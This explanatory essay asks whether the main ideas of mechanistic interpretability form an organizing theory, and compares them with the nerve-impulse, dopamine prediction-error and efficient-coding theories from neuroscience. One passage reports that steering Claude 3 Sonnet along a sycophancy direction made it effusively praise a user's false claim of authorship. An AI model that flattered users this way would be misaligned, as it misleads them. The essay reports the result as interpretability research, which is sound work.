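# Do superposition, linear representation, universality and natural abstractions amount to a theory? Interpretability judged by the standards of neuroscience

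## Four ideas that might unify interpretability

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. People choose its general design, its training data and the procedure that adjusts the numbers, but nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those rules. In its mechanistic branch, researchers record the numbers that pass through a network as it runs, look for parts that correspond to something recognisable, and change those parts to see whether the output changes as expected.

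Interpretability has many findings about particular networks, but it is less clear that it has a theory. The usual candidates are superposition, the linear representation hypothesis, universality and the natural abstraction hypothesis. Neuroscience offers a standard for judging them because it faces a similar problem with brains and has a few theories that worked. Those theories were compact, predicted measurable quantities, passed tests they might have failed, and gained support later when experimenters found the parts the theories had posited. An idea that did as much for neural networks would be an *organizing theory*, one that specifies in advance what researchers must observe across many cases. The alternative is a *descriptive framework*, a vocabulary and tools for reporting findings, which can be very useful even if it rules out few possible results.

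### The basic vocabulary

A network processes its input in *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list on. A layer's output for one input is its *activation vector*, and the length of that list is the layer's *width*. For example, a layer of width four might turn the word "bridge" into (0.2, 0, 1.7, −0.4). Language models have widths in the thousands and compute such a vector for every token, which is a word or fragment of a word. We can picture the vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer is wide.

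Each entry in the list belongs to one *neuron*, and interpretation would be simplest if each neuron stood for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the ideal case: a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher alters it. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, reacts both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

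A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A *feature direction* is the direction in activation space along which a layer is supposed to store that property. The more French the text is, the further its activation vector should extend in that direction. The two terms need to be distinguished because it is disputed whether every feature has such a direction, but the literature often conflates them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. There is also no agreed exact definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally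 affects behaviour connected with it, which is stricter than most everyday usage.

The definition of a feature affects whether these ideas can be tested. Defining a feature as a direction makes the linear representation hypothesis true by definition. Superposition is a claim about how many features a layer holds, so nobody can check it without first deciding what counts as a feature.

Researchers train a *linear probe* to test whether a layer carries a property they have chosen in advance, such as whether the current word is a noun. The probe is a classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the entries in the activation vector. A *sparse autoencoder* does not require researchers to choose a property first. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and its training balances the accuracy of the approximation against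 the number of directions used.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One direction responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The decomposition was far from complete. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, and roughly 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

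An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's activations to test whether the output changes as predicted. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off dictionary directions to see which ones affected the answer, Sacramento. Directions for Bryant, California and capitals were among those with the largest effects. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California direction had little effect. The researchers admit that they partly cherry-picked this example.

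*Steering* is an intervention that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction to produce a behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet normally corrects a user who claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". When researchers held a direction for sycophantic praise at five times its highest observed value, the model instead effusively praised the user's creativity.

### The four candidates

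*Universality* is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features, circuits or representations. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a computation. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality explicitly as speculation in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on image classifiers. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the representations themselves converge.

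The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Researchers had noticed meaningful directions in the vectors that stand for words as early as 2013, but the form in which interpretability researchers now use the idea owes most to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a formal version. For an input x, the activation vector h(x) is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

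h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

Here ρ₁(x) measures how strongly the first property is present in the input, and w₁ is its feature direction, and so on for all n properties. A strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and a weak form covers only some.

*Superposition*, as defined in the same 2022 paper, means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes *interference*, in which a reading of one feature picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If most features are absent most of the time, the interference can be low enough to tolerate. The idea appealed to researchers because it would explain why polysemantic neurons are so common.

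The *natural abstraction hypothesis* comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who set it out in online posts from about 2021. It holds that most details of a system make no difference to anything far away, and that the few that do form a natural summary of the system. In a gas, for example, the position of each molecule stops mattering almost at once, while the temperature and pressure continue to matter. Wentworth claims that very different learners, human or artificial, will arrive at the same summaries because these come from the structure of the world.

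### How the four fit together

The four ideas answer different questions. For a layer of width 1,000, the linear representation hypothesis is about the format in which the layer stores a feature, and superposition is the claim that it stores more than 1,000 features. Testing universality requires a second network, trained separately, to see whether it learns the same features. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a possible explanation for why it would.

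Of the four ideas, only superposition and linear representation are linked by definition. Shi and colleagues, following earlier work, count features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a set accuracy. This definition applies only to features that have directions, so superposition assumes that those features are represented linearly. Linear representation doesn't require superposition, because the layer might store 300 features along 300 perpendicular directions. If it has directions for 1,500 features, some of them must overlap, but whether anything can recover the features' values is still an open question.

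Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but a small example from the same survey shows that they have at least one other explanation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, one on each. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so each looks polysemantic, yet the directions are still perpendicular and no information has been lost. Barez and colleagues cite a further explanation from 2024 work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

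Superposition is also less closely tied to linear representation in practice than in theory. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that networks superpose curved or higher-dimensional structures as well as single directions. If so, evidence against strict linearity would lead researchers to restate superposition, not abandon it. This flexibility is convenient for researchers who use the idea, but it makes superposition harder to refute.

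Universality and linear representation are separate claims, since two networks could share a curved representation, or could each represent everything linearly and have no features in common. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, gives a reason to expect universality, but universality could hold for other reasons. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In some simplified networks the similarity follows from the law of large numbers, and in others from a bias in the training procedure, while evidence from more varied settings suggests that it comes from structure in the data. Only the last explanation resembles Wentworth's, and only partly, because two networks trained on human writing might be similar because they learned the habits of human writers rather than the natural divisions of the world.

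Even if all four ideas were true, they would not yet form one theory. The claims about the format and number of features don't predict which features a network will learn, and the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't explain how a layer would store them.

### Published verdicts

Some of the caution comes from people close to the work. Templeton and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, called features and superposition "a pragmatically useful theory" but said "it still isn't that tested". They also noted that sparse autoencoders are trained for accurate and sparse reconstruction, which is only a proxy for what the researchers want, and that there is no list of a model's true features to compare the result with.

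Two and a half years later, Barez and colleagues reached a similar judgement about the field as a whole. They regard linear representation as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law, and superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis. They find decent support for the weak version of universality and less for the strong one. Their survey's four core hypotheses include these three but not natural abstractions. The fourth is that a language model has privileged access to its own workings.

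Tan (2024), in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, scored linear representation and superposition out of five on three criteria adapted from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature: quality of evidence, generality, and fertility as a basis for further work. Linear representation received 3, 2 and 2, and superposition 3, 4 and 5. Tan described the post as a quick one, and the scores should not carry much weight, but the reasoning behind the low ones is useful. When a researcher fails to find a linear representation of some property, the fault may lie with the dataset or the particular model, or the property may not be a feature of the network at all. The hypothesis survives in every case. Researchers tend to invoke it afterwards, to explain a direction that somebody has already found. Tan gave superposition full marks for fertility on the assumption that the idea is basically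 correct, so that score cannot also count as evidence for it.

Williams and colleagues note that people often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field has a paradigm, that there have been two waves of research within it, and that the second has recently entered a crisis. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a paradigm in Kuhn's sense is a shared framework for thinking about a field, and researchers can share one for years while its central claims remain poorly tested.

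Simon and colleagues expect a real theory to come from a mathematical account of training, which they believe is emerging and call "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. They describe interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science", which they think is natural because meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically; nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats in an image. Their paper lists linear representation among the working assumptions that a theory of training should make precise, derive where they hold, and challenge where they do not. Linear representation would then be a consequence of the theory rather than one of its principles. Interpretability still needs a theory of its own even if it resembles biology, because biology has one in evolution, as Simon and colleagues observe. They hope the study of training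 will play the same part for the mechanisms inside networks.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the problem starts earlier, because the field has no general rules for getting from a finding to a claim about mechanism. A successful probe shows that information is present in a layer, but the network may never use it. An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Neuroscientists met the same problem in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage there recover it. The immediate effect reflected disturbance to downstream circuits and did not isolate the region's own function. Language models present a similar difficulty because later components can partly compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, by an amount that varies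 from input to input. Until researchers agree on how to reason from results like these, they can disagree about whether the same probe or steering experiment supports the linear representation hypothesis.

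## What three neuroscience theories achieved

Neuroscience has no general theory of the brain, but a few theories of particular parts of it have lasted for decades. Three of them make a useful comparison for interpretability because they are such different kinds of theory. The first describes how a nerve fibre carries an electrical impulse, the second describes what a certain group of brain cells signals during learning, and the third is a principle about how the senses should use their limited capacity. They have succeeded to different degrees. The theory of the nerve impulse is among the great successes of biology, and almost no other theory would meet a standard based on it alone.

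### The nerve impulse

A nerve fibre, or axon, carries signals as brief reversals of the voltage across its outer membrane. The inside of a squid's giant axon rests at about 45 millivolts below the outside, swings to about 40 millivolts above it, and returns within a few thousandths of a second. By the early 1950s physiologists had good evidence that sodium ions flowing in cause the upswing and potassium ions flowing out cause the return. They did not know whether these two flows were enough to explain the shape and speed of the impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, answered the question with an equation for the current through a patch of membrane:

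I = C(dV/dt) + gK n⁴(V − VK) + gNa m³h(V − VNa) + gL(V − VL)

Here I is the total current and V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor with capacitance C. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. VK is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow, so V − VK measures the force driving potassium across the membrane. VNa and VL are the corresponding voltages for sodium and the leak. The constants gK and gNa are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, and gL is the fixed conductance of the leak.

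The remaining symbols, n, m and h, are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. Each follows the same kind of rule. For n it is

dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn

where the rates αₙ and βₙ depend only on the voltage. The powers are there because of a peculiarity in the measurements: when the voltage rises, the potassium conductance increases after a delay, but when the voltage drops, the conductance falls at once. A fourth power behaves like this. When n has climbed halfway from 0 to 1, n⁴ is still only 0.06, but when n slips from 1 to 0.9, n⁴ loses a third of its value.

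Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical picture to go with the algebra. In this picture, potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles are all in the right position. Each is there with probability n, so the chance that all four are in place is n⁴. Sodium needs three such particles in place, each with probability m, and a separate blocking particle out of the way, with probability h, so the chance that sodium can cross is m³h.

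Hodgkin and Huxley obtained the constants using a voltage clamp, in which a feedback circuit holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current that flows. With the voltage fixed, there is no impulse and the first term of the equation is zero. They separated the sodium and potassium currents, measured how each changed over time at many voltages, and chose formulas for the rates that fitted those records. They used the equation to calculate what the membrane would do with the clamp off only after they had fitted these formulas.

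Calculating a travelling impulse was laborious because the equation includes the impulse's speed, which is not known in advance. Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a speed and worked through the solution step by step. If the guess was wrong, the computed voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, and only the correct speed brought it back to rest. For a fibre 0.238 millimetres in radius, whose internal resistance and membrane capacity they had measured, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the measured speed of 21.2.

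The same equation, with the same constants, gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and the right recovery period, during which a second stimulus fails. It also reproduced the small oscillations that follow a weak stimulus, and even the way an axon can fire when an inhibiting current stops. But the computed peaks were too sharp, and the computed exchange of potassium in each impulse was too large, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

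Very little of this was new information about nerves. Hodgkin and Huxley had recorded the impulse from inside an axon in 1939, and other physiologists had measured the accompanying change in conductance in the same year. The agreement was impressive because the constants had not been derived from any recording of an impulse. When constants can be chosen freely, even a wrong model can produce a realistic impulse. Between 1946 and 1948 Huxley computed several impulses by hand, using largely free constants and the wrong assumption that carrier molecules ferry the ions across the membrane. One had a fairly realistic shape and travelled at 18.4 metres per second, almost the same figure as in 1952. Voltage-clamp experiments later ruled out the detailed carrier model because they did not show the large outward current that it required before the inward one.

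Hodgkin and Huxley thought their 1952 result showed that fairly simple changes in permeability are enough to explain the impulse. But they wrote of the four particles and the three particles that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the potassium data better than a fourth, but they decided the improvement did not justify the extra complication.

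### Finding the parts

If charged particles move inside the membrane when the voltage changes, their movement is a small electric current. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current, found nothing, and concluded that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the largest sodium current. Two groups finally recorded such currents in 1973, one in frog muscle and one in the squid axon (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023, *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*). In the axon, Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla blocked the sodium current and used pairs of opposite voltage pulses to cancel the ordinary charging of the membrane. The current that remained was about 2% of the maximum sodium current.

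This famous confirmation supports less of the model than people often suppose. Any mechanism that responds to voltage has to move some charge, so almost any account would predict a gating current. The assumption that the particles are independent leads to a more specific prediction. Sodium current flows only when all three particles are in place and stops when any one of them leaves, so when the voltage returns to rest, the gating current should die away three times more slowly than the sodium current. The measured ratio was rarely above 1.2. Later work also showed that the blocking process depends on the activating one, while Hodgkin and Huxley had treated the two as separate.

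The next step was to observe the pathways one at a time. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes how strongly many scientists resisted the idea that ions pass through protein pores. At a 1966 meeting, a session chair at first forbade speakers to use the word "channel", then allowed it on condition that it implied no mechanism. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass pipette against a muscle fibre, isolated a patch of about ten square micrometres, and saw current switch on and off in steps as single channels opened and closed. Those channels respond to a chemical messenger, but by 1980 researchers had also recorded from single sodium channels.

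Biologists determined the sodium channel's amino acid sequence in 1984. It has four similar domains, each containing a segment with several positive charges, which looked like the long-sought voltage sensor. Researchers then altered the corresponding segment in a related potassium channel and found that neutralising any of its first four charges greatly reduced the gating current. X-ray structures later showed the sensor within the channel.

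In their history of gating currents, Catacuzzeno and colleagues point out that a typical potassium channel has four subunits, matching n⁴, and that three of the sodium channel's four domains control activation, matching m³. They call this a remarkable prediction, which seems generous. Hodgkin and Huxley picked the fourth power because it was simple and fitted well enough, so the match is probably partly luck. It is more certain that charges inside the membrane do move with the voltage and open the channel. Physiologists established this with electrical recording, genetics and crystallography, none of which relied on the 1952 equations being right.

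### Reward prediction error

Dopamine neurons are a small group of cells in the midbrain that send the chemical dopamine to many other regions. According to the reward prediction error theory, their firing reports the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s to model animal learning and to train machines. It was not designed to fit recordings from dopamine neurons. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give it as

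δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the learner's current estimate of the total reward still to come in the trial. (V is not voltage here.) The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ(t), is the prediction error. After each trial the learner adjusts its estimates in proportion to the error.

Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a few steps later, and let γ be 1. At first the learner expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate for that moment rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.19. The learner also adjusts the estimate for each earlier moment towards the estimate for the next one, so the expectation spreads backwards until it reaches the light. It stops there if nothing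 predicts the light. The errors before and after training are as follows.

| Situation | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, juice withheld | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Recordings from monkeys show the same pattern. In one task, the animals learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst after the light, and the juice had no effect on them. When the juice did not come, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

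Schultz had made many of these recordings before anyone compared them with the formula, so the formula matched facts that were already known. But Schultz and colleagues also made two predictions. If one light reliably precedes a second light and then juice, the response should move to the first light. If the second light is then left out, firing should dip at the moment it would have appeared.

A more demanding test used an effect called *blocking*. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound is then added to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, even though food always follows it. According to the theory, this is because the light already predicts the food, which leaves no prediction error to learn from. In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) tested for blocking in the dopamine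 neurons of monkeys. They first taught the monkeys that one picture predicted juice and another did not. They then added a new picture to each and gave juice after both pairs. Both new pictures were followed by juice equally often, so neurons that only tracked pairing with reward should have responded to both alike. Instead, the neurons responded mainly to the new picture whose partner had not predicted juice, and the monkeys' behaviour showed the same difference.

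These recordings could not show that dopamine causes learning. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013), Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this with optogenetics, a technique that makes genetically modified neurons fire when a laser shines on them. In a blocking experiment, they activated rats' dopamine neurons when the fully expected reward arrived, which should artificially supply the prediction error that is normally missing. These rats learned more about the added cue than control rats that received the same stimulation at other times.

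The result fits the theory, but it doesn't settle what the dopamine signal contains. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three further optogenetic experiments in rats. On the standard account, stimulation after a cue should make the cue valuable. Instead, the rats learned which event followed the cue, whether or not that event was a reward. Dopamine promoted learning in these experiments, but it was a kind of learning that the simple formula doesn't describe.

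### A rival account of dopamine

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals learn by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal treats a cue as a likely cause of reward if it has preceded rewards more often than chance would explain, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times without warning. If dopamine signaled prediction error, the response should not have grown as the mice got used to receiving rewards in that place, but it did.

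Supporters of prediction error replied with experiments. Qian and colleagues trained mice to associate a cue with a reward, then weakened the association by adding extra rewards. The response to the original cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they had their own cue. A forward-looking learner should show this pattern, because unannounced rewards raise the level of reward it expects even without the cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes that this result favors prediction error. If the mice treated the two cues as similar, every reward still followed a familiar kind of cue when the extra rewards were cued, so a backward-looking learner would also have kept its association.

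ANCCR has made successful predictions. Dopamine sometimes ramps up as a reward approaches, and the model predicted this would happen only when the gaps between trials are short. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that ramps appeared when the gap was short and a changing tone signalled that the reward was getting closer, and disappeared when the gap was long. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) compares how quickly two parts of the dopamine response develop. The response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials in which the reward was omitted, but the dip at the missing reward took about 107. The usual prediction error models predict that the two develop together or that the dip comes first. According to the paper, though, a modified version in which animals learn the timing of the reward after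 they learn that it is coming might explain the delay.

That concession points to the weak spot in the prediction error theory. To calculate V(t), a researcher must also decide how the brain represents the animal's situation, including the time since the last cue, and this choice affects what the theory predicts. Schultz and colleagues admitted in 1997 that almost nothing was known about this representation, and gave each moment after the cue its own adjustable weight. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) studied mice choosing between two options whose payoffs switched without notice. Dopamine matched a prediction error well if the model also assumed that the mice estimated the probability of each hidden state. This is good evidence for one version of the theory, but because researchers can change the representation, it is hard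 to say which result would refute the theory as a whole. The dispute with ANCCR is still open in late 2026.

### Efficient coding

Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their input to carry as much information as possible with limited resources. This idea, now called efficient coding, is about what neurons are good at rather than what they are made of. Simon Laughlin turned it into a calculation in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity* (1981).

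Laughlin studied a cell in the blowfly's eye that receives signals from the light receptors and responds to contrast with a graded change in voltage. The voltage can only vary over a limited range, and noise blurs nearby levels together, so the cell can signal only so many distinct levels of contrast. Which contrasts should it spend them on? If the noise is the same at every level, the cell carries most information when it uses every level equally often. Let p(c) be the probability density of contrast c in the fly's surroundings, and let r(c) be the cell's response as a fraction of its full range. Equal use then requires

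dr/dc = p(c), and therefore r(c) = ∫ p(u) du, taken over all contrasts u below c.

The cell's response to a contrast, as a share of its range, should equal the fraction of natural contrasts that lie below it. If 30% of natural contrasts are lower than some value, the cell should respond to that value at 30% of its range. The response curve will be steep where contrasts are common and flat where they are rare, so the cell best distinguishes the contrasts that occur most often.

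Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes such as woodland with a scanning light detector, and used their cumulative distribution as the predicted response curve. Recordings from the fly's cells followed it closely. The prediction used no data from the neuron except to scale the response to its full range. Still, the match to this one curve would have meant less if the theory had predicted nothing else, because many S-shaped curves look alike.

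Forty years later the principle led to a less obvious prediction, about the layout of the retina. The cells that send signals from the eye to the brain come in many types. Each cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, and the patches of each type tile the whole field, forming a *mosaic*. Many types come in pairs, with ON cells responding to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. *Inter-mosaic coordination of retinal receptive fields* (Suva Roy and colleagues, 2021) calculated how the two mosaics of a pair should lie relative to each other to carry the most information about natural scenes. The best arrangement was anti-aligned, with the centres of the patches in one mosaic further from those in the other than expected by chance.

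Researchers studying cat anatomy had earlier concluded that the ON and OFF mosaics were positioned independently, so the prediction could easily have failed. Roy and colleagues tested it on recordings from rat and primate retinas. ON and OFF mosaics were anti-aligned when their cells responded to the same visual feature and independent when they responded to different features.

Efficient coding doesn't define "as much information as possible" until someone specifies the noise, the penalties and the limits. In Laughlin's case, noise that grew with the response would have given a different optimal curve. The mosaics are an even clearer example. Na Young Jun and two of the same collaborators showed in another 2021 paper, *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*, that the optimum can switch from anti-aligned to aligned depending on the noise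 and the statistics of the images. If the retinal mosaics had turned out to be aligned, a supporter of the theory could have chosen a noise level that predicted alignment. The test is therefore evidence for the theory only to the extent that researchers can justify their noise level independently of the layout it is meant to explain. Variants of the theory add other penalties. Sparse coding, a forerunner of superposition, penalises a code for having many neurons active at once.

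### Prediction and retrodiction

In these cases, a theory relates to a fact in one of three ways. In *fitting*, researchers adjust the theory until it matches the fact, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with their voltage-clamp records. A good fit shows that the theory is flexible enough to match the fact, which is only weak evidence that it is true. In *retrodiction*, researchers derive a fact that was already known but was not used to set any part of the theory, such as the speed of the squid's nerve impulse or the shift of the dopamine burst from juice to light. In *prediction*, they state a result before anyone has observed it, as with the size of the gating current and the arrangement of the retinal mosaics.

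Retrodiction can be strong evidence, as Hodgkin and Huxley's work on the squid axon shows, but it is easier to get wrong than prediction. Someone who knows the answer can steer towards it through choices that never appear in the list of constants, such as which equation to try or which result to publish. The risk is greater with artificial networks because experiments on them are quick. Hodgkin and Huxley had about a month in the summer of 1949 to collect their main data, whereas an interpretability researcher can look through a hundred layers in an afternoon and report the one where the pattern is clear. But anyone can also train a new network and test a prediction on it, so there is less excuse for relying on retrodiction alone.

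### The four marks

The first thing the three theories have in common is *compactness*. An account is compact if someone can list its assumptions and adjustable constants, and the list stays nearly the same as the account covers more cases. Hodgkin and Huxley's squid equations contain about twenty constants, but they are compact because the same set covered the impulse, its recovery and its oscillations. For artificial neural networks, the list has to include the definition of a feature. If researchers need a new definition, or a new shape of representation, each time they study another model, the account is not compact, even if its main claim can be stated briefly.

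A theory makes a *quantitative prediction* when it gives a value or a curve for something measurable, without using measurements of that thing, and precisely enough that measurement could prove it wrong. Retrodictions count if they meet the same conditions. Laughlin's curve is a good model for network research because both its inputs, the statistics of the environment and the limits of the cell, have close equivalents in networks. For example, a theory might predict the amount of interference between features from the width of a layer and the frequency of each feature in the training data. A probe's 90% accuracy is a measurement, and it tests a theory only if the theory implied a figure beforehand.

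A theory passes a *risky test* when its supporters state the outcome in advance, at least one serious rival implies a different outcome, and the opposite outcome would have counted against the theory itself. The blocking experiment with monkeys meets all three conditions. The last is the hardest for interpretability, because researchers can explain away a failed search for a feature in so many ways, as Tan observed of linear representation. They can reduce the problem by fixing the definition of the feature, the data and the measure of success before they look. They also need a rival for comparison, which may be as simple as an untrained network of the same size. If the pattern appears there too, training did not produce it.

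*Mechanistic confirmation* needs the most adapting for neural networks. In neuroscience, it means that somebody later discovers the parts a theory posited, using a method that does not assume the theory. Hodgkin and Huxley posited charges that nobody could then detect, and finding them took decades and new instruments. Anyone who has a neural network can read every weight from the start, but that does not reveal what each weight does. For a network, mechanistic confirmation can therefore mean that researchers find the posited structure with an independent tool, and then show by intervention that it has the function the theory assigns to it. This definition is adapted for the comparison and is not an established standard in either field.

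Both halves of the definition are necessary. A sparse autoencoder describes any activations as sums of directions, so the directions it finds cannot by themselves confirm that the network stores features as directions. An intervention can also succeed without distinguishing between rival explanations. Steinberg and colleagues made rats learn by stimulating dopamine neurons, but other accounts of dopamine also allow for that. The change in a network's output must therefore be the one the theory predicts, and preferably one that its rivals do not predict.

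The three neuroscience theories do not score equally on these marks.

| Theory | Compactness | Quantitative prediction | Risky test passed | Mechanistic confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulse | High: about twenty constants, reused unchanged | Speed within about 11%, among many others | Yes for the claim that two ion flows suffice; independent particles failed | Strong, with corrections to how the parts move |
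| Reward prediction error | One formula, plus a choice about how the brain represents situations | Mostly the timing and sign of responses | Yes, blocking | Partial and disputed |
| Efficient coding | One principle, plus costs and limits for each case | Yes, the fly's response curve | Yes, the retinal mosaics, given the assumed noise | Not applicable: it posits no particular part |

### Where a framework becomes a theory

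These cases suggest that an *organizing theory* needs the first three marks in more than one system or kind of experiment. A theory that posits a particular structure also needs the fourth. Without it, the theory may still predict well, as the squid equations did for twenty years, but good predictions alone don't show that the parts it posits exist.

A *descriptive framework* lacks the second or third mark, usually because it can accommodate almost any result. Neuroscience has very good ones, such as the receptive field, which is the region of the visual field where a stimulus changes a neuron's firing. Physiologists could hardly describe the visual system without it, but no experiment could refute it, because it is a way of reporting what each neuron does. In practice, one can tell a theory from a descriptive framework by asking which result would have led the idea's users to give it up,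 and whether they said so before the experiment.

Efficient coding is close to the boundary between a framework and a theory. As a general principle it is a framework, because almost any neuron's behaviour is optimal under some set of costs. Once a researcher has fixed the costs and limits on independent grounds, it becomes a theory of that neuron and can be wrong. Its achievements are therefore a fairer standard for ideas about neural networks than those of Hodgkin and Huxley, who studied a single membrane with two main currents and warned that their equations, as they stood, applied only to the isolated giant axon of the squid. A language model has billions of weights and no comparable part that does one job alone. To count as an organizing theory, an idea about networks should at least match what efficient coding has done. Its definitions should be fixed first, a number or pattern should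 follow from them, and that prediction should hold in networks that played no part in suggesting the idea.

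## A toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions

The best evidence that superposition can happen comes from networks small enough to analyse by hand. In a real network, nobody has a list of the features, so nobody can compare their number with the layer's width. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves.

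### The model

The input is a list of n numbers, and each number is by definition one feature. On most inputs a given feature is zero. With probability p it is active, and then it takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The network compresses the n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

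W is a grid of weights with one column, Wᵢ, for each feature i. This column is the feature's direction, so h is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover the value of feature i, the network multiplies h by the same column Wᵢ and adds an adjustable constant bᵢ, called the bias. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

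Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average value of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

Superposition depends on the ReLU. In a similar network without one, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The second is the interference, and it grows as directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues point out that in this linear case it never pays to store more than m features. The ReLU changes the balance because it makes some interference free. If only feature i is active and Wⱼ points more than 90 degrees away from Wᵢ, the reading for feature j is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. A negative bias can remove small positive interference as well, though it also shrinks the readings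 of features that really are present.

With two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, the network stored more features when they were rarer. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

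### Two features in one dimension

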